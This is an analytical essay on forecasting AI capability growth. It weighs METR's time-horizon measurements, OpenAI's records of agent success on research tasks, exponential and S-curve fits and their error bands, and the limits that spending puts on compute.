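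The time horizon describes the length of the tasks a system can do, not how long the system works on them, which METR ignores. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour typically does some one-hour tasks reliably and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

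*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the time horizons of well-known models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR needs tasks that a system fails at to find the length at which it starts to fail, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

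The older values are steadier. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its new January 2026 task set, most of the results lay within the earlier confidence intervals.

### Two shapes from the same years

Between December 2024 and February 2026, the longest time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase. The ECI frontier, at 14 points a year, gained about 16 points. The two trends are compatible, although the first looks explosive and the second steady. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold rise each year. The ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so whether AI's improvement looks exponential depends on which measure a forecaster plots.

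In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects on these grounds to extrapolating AI's progress at all. He argues that to call AI's improvement exponential, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for heat, and that AI ability has no such scale. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but Lewis thinks we can't infer from it how much better, since a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

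He is right that there is no neutral scale, and that this undermines a lot of talk about acceleration and walls. But forecasting a date only requires a scale on which past progress was regular and the end point has a known value. Units of progress don't have to feel equally large along the whole scale. Suppose the time horizon was one hour last year and is two hours now, and the end point is eight hours. If the horizon gains an hour every year, reaching the end point takes six more years, and if it doubles every year, it takes two. Relabelling the axis in doublings doesn't change which of these is correct. Another measurement next year would help distinguish them, because it will be nearer three hours or nearer four.

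Past regularity can be partly luck, though, and it depends on how the scale relates to task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian examined this for the time horizon.

### When equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task adds the same amount to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. They replaced log₂(*t*) with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall.

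The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was in the flat stretch, so it probably represents less progress than a tenfold rise elsewhere.

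A more flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on data that weren't used to fit it. They sorted the tasks into 79 families of related tasks, divided the families into five groups, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The flexible curve did better on all twelve of their scoring measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

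Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's ability directly, in the arbitrary units of item-response theory. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with misleading labels on part of its vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend, and the fit that produces the horizons does not use release dates.

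The task-length labels matter more for extrapolating progress than for describing its history. METR's tasks, in the version analysed, go up to about 30 hours. Forecasting when AI will manage a month-long project requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate beyond the lengths METR has tested. If difficulty again levelled off over some range of lengths, the date would be earlier, and if it rose steeply, the date would be later.

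The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for the small number of human attempts and for failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. If METR's human times are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check this.

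### What the tests leave out

Even perfectly measured horizons would apply only to work that resembles METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes through METR's own list of ways the original tasks differ from real ones. A program can mark every answer, which rules out work that requires value judgements. The system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

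That conclusion goes too far. A system that couldn't do self-contained software tasks would be unlikely to do messy ones, so the trend is evidence about a necessary ability. But it is a poor guide to jobs in which the time a task takes humans doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found only a weak relationship for tasks about understanding video, and that other researchers found little relationship across a broad range of paid work. One can still calculate a time horizon without that relationship, but it won't help much in predicting which tasks the system can do. HLMI covers every task, so a forecaster can't use this scale alone to estimate how far away it is.

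METR tried to fill some of the gaps with an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on work that a program can check.

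The results were different on the new tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have also improved at these tasks. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. Presumably a design can meet the bar without being useful, or the rating covers more than the finished design.

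A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is of little use to a forecaster, because the grades have an order but no unit and so give no doubling time. They also rest on the opinions of a small group of experts. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. Very long tasks are also hard to measure. Timing several experts on a project that takes weeks is expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

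The difference between checkable work and judgement probably has to do with how models are trained. Developers have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check the result. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on. This also affects the ECI and similar indices. METR reviewed an index of this type at Anthropic and warned that it covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

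METR has also tried measuring ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR put the human cost at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. The models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

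This measure has the advantages of counting partial success and including the cost of experiments. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no genuine progress, so the measure is still at zero and will have no doubling time until it rises. Even then, the human cost used in the comparison is very uncertain. Extrapolating this measure will require several more generations of models.

### Success on real research tasks

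Records of AI at work avoid the artificial tasks. OpenAI's researchers routinely delegate work to coding agents, AI systems that can write and run programs over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the agents finish such work without human help.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

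Success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If the end point is automating all of a researcher's work, the lowest of these figures matters most.

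The success rate doubled from 23% to 46%, but it can't keep growing exponentially, because one more doubling would give 92% and the next would exceed 100%. OpenAI also cautions that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). If researchers have learned to avoid requests that agents bungle, the rate will rise even if the agents are no better, whereas if they have started delegating harder tasks, it will understate the improvement. METR's benchmark doesn't have this problem, because its tasks stay the same when the models change.

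### Do benchmark trends overstate real work?

Naam uses these records to argue that the well-known charts badly mislead people about real work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, a figure he had already adjusted upward to account for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Converting the latest ECI scores into time horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, which predicted very rapid AI progress in 2025, was more than a hundred times too high.

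Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined, as Naam acknowledges. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but an expert who already knows the field might do it up to ten times faster. The same piece of work could count as ten hours in METR's benchmark and one hour at OpenAI. METR and the AI 2027 forecasters both expected a gap of this kind. If the full factor of ten applies, benchmarks still overstate real performance three- or fourfold.

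Under exponential growth, even a large gap between the benchmark and real work can mean a fairly short delay, provided the gap stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the four-month doubling time METR has reported, real work would lag the benchmark by about twenty months. Naam acknowledges this, noting that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. If he is right, real work is falling further behind the benchmark, and the benchmark's growth rate is the wrong one to project.

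The best reply to Naam is that his result depends on the 80% standard. We can roughly check this by applying METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's published success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks.

| Time horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

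At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, not far short of the 3.4-fold that a four-month doubling would give, but at 80% success it barely grew. Agents got much better at long tasks, but their success came to depend less on task length, so they were still unreliable on many short tasks.

These figures are very rough. Both 80% horizons lie well outside the two ranges they come from, and if the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, that month's 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The tasks researchers delegated may also have changed. Seven months of such data can't establish that real work follows the benchmark trend or that Naam's gap is widening.

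His point about the level is well supported. A 12-hour time horizon does not mean that an AI can take over 12 hours of an expert's own work. In an earlier post from September, OpenAI expected overall research progress to lag behind its measures of agent use and success, since research has many other bottlenecks.

Choosing a measure therefore also means choosing a standard of reliability. A 50% success rate may be enough when a person can check the result in a minute and run the agent again. For work that nobody will check, even 80% is too low. The horizon at a higher success rate is shorter and, according to OpenAI's figures, may be growing more slowly.

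## Fitting a curve and reading off a date

After choosing a measure of ability, a forecaster has to decide which years to fit, what shape of curve to draw, what value counts as the end point, and how wide an error band to put around the date. The time horizon is convenient for working through these choices because it has no upper limit and is measured in hours of human work.

### Which years to fit

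METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends on the start date chosen for the fit. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, each ending in late 2025, on both its old and new task sets. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Old task set | New task set |
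|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The later the window starts, the faster the growth. But changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were much the same. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. (The 2019 figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old values for the three models released before 2023.)

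The confidence intervals are too narrow for forecasting. They estimate how much the doubling time would vary if METR drew a new set of tasks, but they don't account for the possibility that the trend could change after 2025.

### From a doubling time to a date

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Suppose the end point is a task that would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon has to double about seven times (log₂(125) ≈ 6.97). This would take 3.7 years at 196 days per doubling, or 1.7 years at 89 days.

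The table gives the same calculation for a working month of 167 hours and a forty-year career of 80,000 hours. The last row uses a straight line in hours, rising 5.3 hours a year from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 16 hours three years later.

| Growth assumed | A month's task | A year's task | A career's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
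| Doubling every 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |
| Doubling every 89 days | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Straight line | 28 years | 373 years | 15,000 years |

Counting from March 2026, the three exponential extrapolations reach year-long tasks in late 2029, September 2028 and November 2027. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months on METR's earlier chart, which gives a date of mid-2028.

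The data behind the 373-year figure are good, but a straight line fits them badly. A straight line from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview would put the best horizon at about nine hours in December 2024, when o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also compares several curves on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fits much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date.

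The choice between exponentials matters less, but it still moves the date by two years. In November 2026, eight months after the starting point, the three doubling times implied horizons of about 39, 60 and 112 hours. Measurements on the January task set can't distinguish these horizons, because the set contains no task longer than 30 hours and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help.

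### What the target means

As in the earlier examples, moving the end point changes an exponential forecast fairly little. Moving it from a year to a career, which is forty times as long, adds only 1.3 years to the fastest projection and 2.9 to the slowest.

It is less obvious what counts as a 2,000-hour task. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't be split into independent parts. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI could do a year's worth of short tasks without having a one-year horizon. Because METR times people who are new to a project, a system with a one-year horizon would match a new hire's first year on a software project, which would be impressive but well short of HLMI.

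AI may be much further behind on other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field is a hundredth of its horizon in software but grows at the same rate, it would reach the same length 1.6 to 3.6 years later, though some fields may have no such trend.

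The required success rate also changes the target. When Mythos Preview appeared, some commentators worried that it had broken METR's chart by solving nearly all of its tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that this is true only if a 50% success rate is enough, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, a forecaster who requires 80% should add between ten months and two years to the dates above.

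### How wrong the starting point could be

Horizons near the top of METR's range are very uncertain. In a March 2026 post, METR (2026) examined how much the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on METR's modelling choices.

Failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a task that should take only a few minutes. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Across all the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

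The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. Leaving out the tasks METR has published, about 15% of the set, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

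The task lengths are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates were within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more. The largest values in noisy data are likely to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labelled. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

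These seemingly large errors translate into short delays. If the true horizon was 7 hours instead of 12, the forecast milestone would arrive three-quarters of a doubling later, or between two and five months. Even the full confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans only 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

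All of the projections so far assume that growth stays exponential until it reaches the target. An S-curve that levels off at a ceiling γ has the formula

*h* = γ / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* is the horizon at time *t*, *k* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the inflection point, where *h* is half of γ. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the curve is almost the same as the exponential *E* = γ × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). Doubling the ceiling γ and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves *E* unchanged. Early data can therefore determine the exponential quite well but barely constrain the ceiling.

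A little algebra shows how late the difference appears:

*h* / *E* = 1 − *h* / γ

When the S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that percentage below the exponential. For example, it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and has been doubling every four months. With a ceiling of 160 hours, it would now be 10% below the exponential and would never reach 2,000 hours. With a ceiling of 16,000 hours, it would be 0.1% below and would reach 2,000 hours only about three weeks later than the exponential. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so METR could not tell a 10% shortfall from a 0.1% one. The shortfall reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point, though several models in a row below the exponential would reveal the slowdown somewhat sooner.

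METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve. The first is that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, which it says makes the curve a poor fit. This isn't quite right, since an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as any exponential. The second, better reason is that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

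### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point of their best-fitting curve had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR's original analysis had put it far in the future.

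Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured error. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. On the old task set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes, so in their fit a 20% error counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model. The fit in minutes therefore mostly describes the last year or so, when the horizon rose by fairly even amounts, from 94 minutes in April 2025 to 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. An S-curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit places the inflection in that period.

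The logarithmic fit seems better suited to forecasting from these data because METR's uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon. The interval is 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4. A fit in minutes puts most of the weight on the longest horizons, which are the least certain in minutes.

The simple S-curve also implies a ceiling, which we can use to test it. The horizon at the inflection point is half the ceiling. METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve should have been at roughly 103 minutes in early June. The ceiling is then about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

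| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old task set | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new task set | 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, new task set | at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 |

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, so a model had passed the implied ceiling nearly two months before the preprint's date of 9 February 2026. This alone proves little, because the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. The later models are measured on different tasks, but that doesn't explain how far they exceed the ceiling. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same amount gives 5.3 hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and a third of the one for Mythos Preview.

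### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model. They think two technologies lie behind the trend: the base language model, and training that teaches it to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In their formula the two multiply:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms both depend on the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both functions are S-curves, the fitted inflection points, where growth starts to slow, are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Growth in the base model would thus have started to slow just as reasoning took over.

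They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and the data. Its square root gives the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves multiplied | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 54 minutes |

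This comparison can't settle much. The simple S-curve is the only one fitted by minimising squared misses in minutes, so we should expect it to come first on that criterion. The two exponentials in the last row become a single one when the reasoning term is set close to zero, so a fair fit could not do worse than METR's curve. The miss is three times as large because the researchers fitted the component models by a different method, to success and failure on individual tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

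They also prove a theorem about why such growth can look exponential and then stop. It concerns the product of *k* S-curves with ceilings of 1 and evenly spaced inflection points. Long before its inflection, each curve grows in proportion to e^*x*, where *x* is time, so the product grows in proportion to e^(*kx*). After the first inflection, one curve has nearly stopped growing, and the product's growth rate falls from *k* to about *k* − 1. The rate falls by about one more at each further inflection. After the last, the product has almost stopped growing and lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. With four curves, the doubling time would be a third longer after the first inflection, twice as long after the second and four times as long after the third.

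The theorem therefore predicts that the doubling time gets longer as the components run out. METR's doubling times instead got shorter, from 196 days over the whole record to 89 days since 2024. The fitted model can produce this speed-up because reasoning enters as 1 plus a growing term, which contributes almost nothing at first and then rises quickly, but in the theorem every component grows at full speed from the beginning. The proof supports the general idea of staggered S-curves, but it doesn't describe the acceleration the fitted model was meant to explain.

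The two-component forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Extending the exponential from 173 minutes in November 2025 at 196 days per doubling gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in July 2026, or ten if we allow for the change of tasks. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours four months earlier, so both curves were too low before they separated. The exponential growth on checkable tasks in METR's November update is further evidence against an early plateau.

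Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, but they did not claim to have a reliable forecast. They say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, with plateauing growth as a serious alternative. Their specific ceiling has proved wrong, but their point still holds. If the past trend came from several technologies, each of which slows down in turn, then extending the line assumes that another will arrive in time, and a curve fitted to past horizons cannot show whether it will.

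### Error bands from other technologies

AI's record is too short to show how far exponential forecasts usually miss, but other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only data from the preceding few years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

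They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock of typical size *K*. A shock is permanent, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's ended. By contrast, fitting a line to the whole record treats each year's departure from the line as temporary. A random-walk forecast therefore starts at the latest value instead of at the fitted line.

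Suppose the forecaster has *m* years of data and looks τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

- The future shocks add up. Each has variance *K*², so τ of them contribute *K*²τ.
- The estimated trend is slightly wrong. Averaging *m* yearly changes gives it a variance of *K*²/*m*. Projecting it τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which contributes *K*²τ²/*m*.

Adding these gives:

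variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

With seven years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/7, or 24.3. With fifty years of data it is 10 + 100/50, or 12. The typical error is the square root, so it falls from 4.9 to 3.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock, about 30% less. Even unlimited past data would lower it only to 3.2, because the shocks of the next ten years would still be unpredictable.

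How much a longer record helps depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The table shows typical errors in units of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | 2 years of data | 7 years of data | 50 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 36 | 20 | 10 |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows *K*. Estimating *K* from the same data multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With that correction, fifty years of data give an error about 40% smaller than seven years of data do when forecasting ten years ahead. With three years of data or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer.

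Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts reaching up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five years of changes. Errors grew with time roughly as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks come in runs, with one good year tending to follow another. Adjusting the formula for this made it fit the data. Progress at the longest ranges was also slightly slower than forecast, though this is based on far fewer cases.

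Their choice of sample may make the method look slightly better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the middle of a promising trend doesn't know whether the technology would fail that test over its whole record. Still, the bands are wide. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on them, yet they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

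### An error band for the time horizon

These results give a rough error band for the 3.7-year projection. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with *K* equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. A doubling time of 196 days is a rate of 1.29 a year, which gives a *K* of about 1.0. With seven years of data, the typical error 3.7 years ahead is 2.4 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 11 (e^2.4). If the central forecast for late 2029 is 2,000 hours, one standard error either way gives a range of about 180 to 22,000 hours. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the factor from 11 to about 20.

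A factor of 11 is 3.5 doublings, which take nearly two years at the slow rate. The date for a year-long task then becomes roughly late 2029, give or take two years. That range doesn't allow for errors in the task lengths or a change of trend.

This transfer is crude because the time horizon isn't a cost and has grown faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's sample, where DNA sequencing had the highest rate, 0.84. METR's line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but any quantity that rises steeply for years will give a high figure, including a random walk whose future is very uncertain.

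### Long windows or short ones

Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they lengthened the data window from 4 years to 16, so older data helped for those technologies. The same reasoning supports using a fifty-year record of AI, but only if the trend never changes. If it changes, the older years bias the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies.

Training compute provides an example of each mistake. Someone who extended the 21-month doubling time of 1952–2010 for another twelve years would have predicted roughly a 120-fold rise by 2022. Compute instead doubled every six months, which amounts to a rise of about 17 million-fold. Extrapolating from a short window gave too high a prediction. At the 3.4-month doubling time measured up to 2018, GPT-3 would have used several hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it used only about 1.5 times as much.

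Recent forecasts of the time horizon show that relying on the long window can lead to underestimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, describes a forecast for the end of 2026 made when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The author allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least sometimes on 14 of the 19 software tasks thought to take people more than eight hours. The author no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

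Over those two and a half months, a doubling time of 196 days would have raised Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 7 hours, and a doubling time of 89 days would have raised it to 9.6 hours. The measured 12 hours was above both but closer to the short window's forecast. The interval of 5 to 66 hours contains all three numbers, so this is weak evidence by itself. Mythos Preview's result of 16 hours or more shortly afterwards strengthens it.

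The gap between 196 and 89 days could be due to chance, depending on how noisy growth is. Even if growth had been steady all along, estimates from the last two years and from all seven would differ, and their difference would have a standard deviation of *K* × √(1/2 − 1/7), or 0.6*K*. The actual gap in yearly growth rates is about 1.6. If *K* is 1.0, that is 2.6 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the noise rises with the faster recent rate, *K* is about 2.2 and the gap is only 1.2 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. People also picked 2024 as the starting year after seeing the data, which makes any break look more convincing than it is.

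Other measures support a real change, though perhaps a narrow one. Epoch AI tested several series for a break and found that three had accelerated, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A fourth series, from tests in which models had no outside tools, did not speed up in the same way, but it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to do software work has more reason to use the short window than one predicting when it will be able to do every task.

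The window also affects claims that progress is accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a lower figure, 1.7, because it left out newer models that the company hadn't yet released.

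The best window therefore depends partly on how far away the target is. Over the next year or two, a short window adds little random error and picks up any recent change, so the 89-day doubling time deserves a lot of weight. Over ten years, a short window's random error is more than 50% larger than a seven-year window's, and a burst of growth has had more time to end. For a target in between, a forecaster can assume the fast rate at first and the slow rate later. If the horizon doubles every 89 days for one more year and every 196 days after that, it reaches a working year after about 2.5 years, in September 2028. The assumption that the burst lasts exactly one more year is arbitrary, and each extra month of fast growth before the target is reached would bring the date forward by more than a month, so the next question is how long the fast growth can continue.

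## Judging whether the growth rate will last

Extrapolating a date means assuming that whatever drove past growth will continue to drive it. Much of AI's growth came from compute, which developers have increased about fivefold a year, mostly by spending more. People who expect progress to slow usually point to limits on that spending. Those who expect it to speed up think AI systems will increasingly do the work of improving AI.

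### Money, power, chips and data

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American cloud companies, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. That was 77% more than in 2025. The world economy produces roughly $115 trillion a year, about 160 times as much. If the companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach a tenth of world output in about five years and all of world output in about nine.

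The growth in spending therefore has to slow within a few years, but compute would still grow because performance per dollar has been improving about 1.5-fold a year. If spending on training levelled off, compute would double about every 20 months instead of every five.

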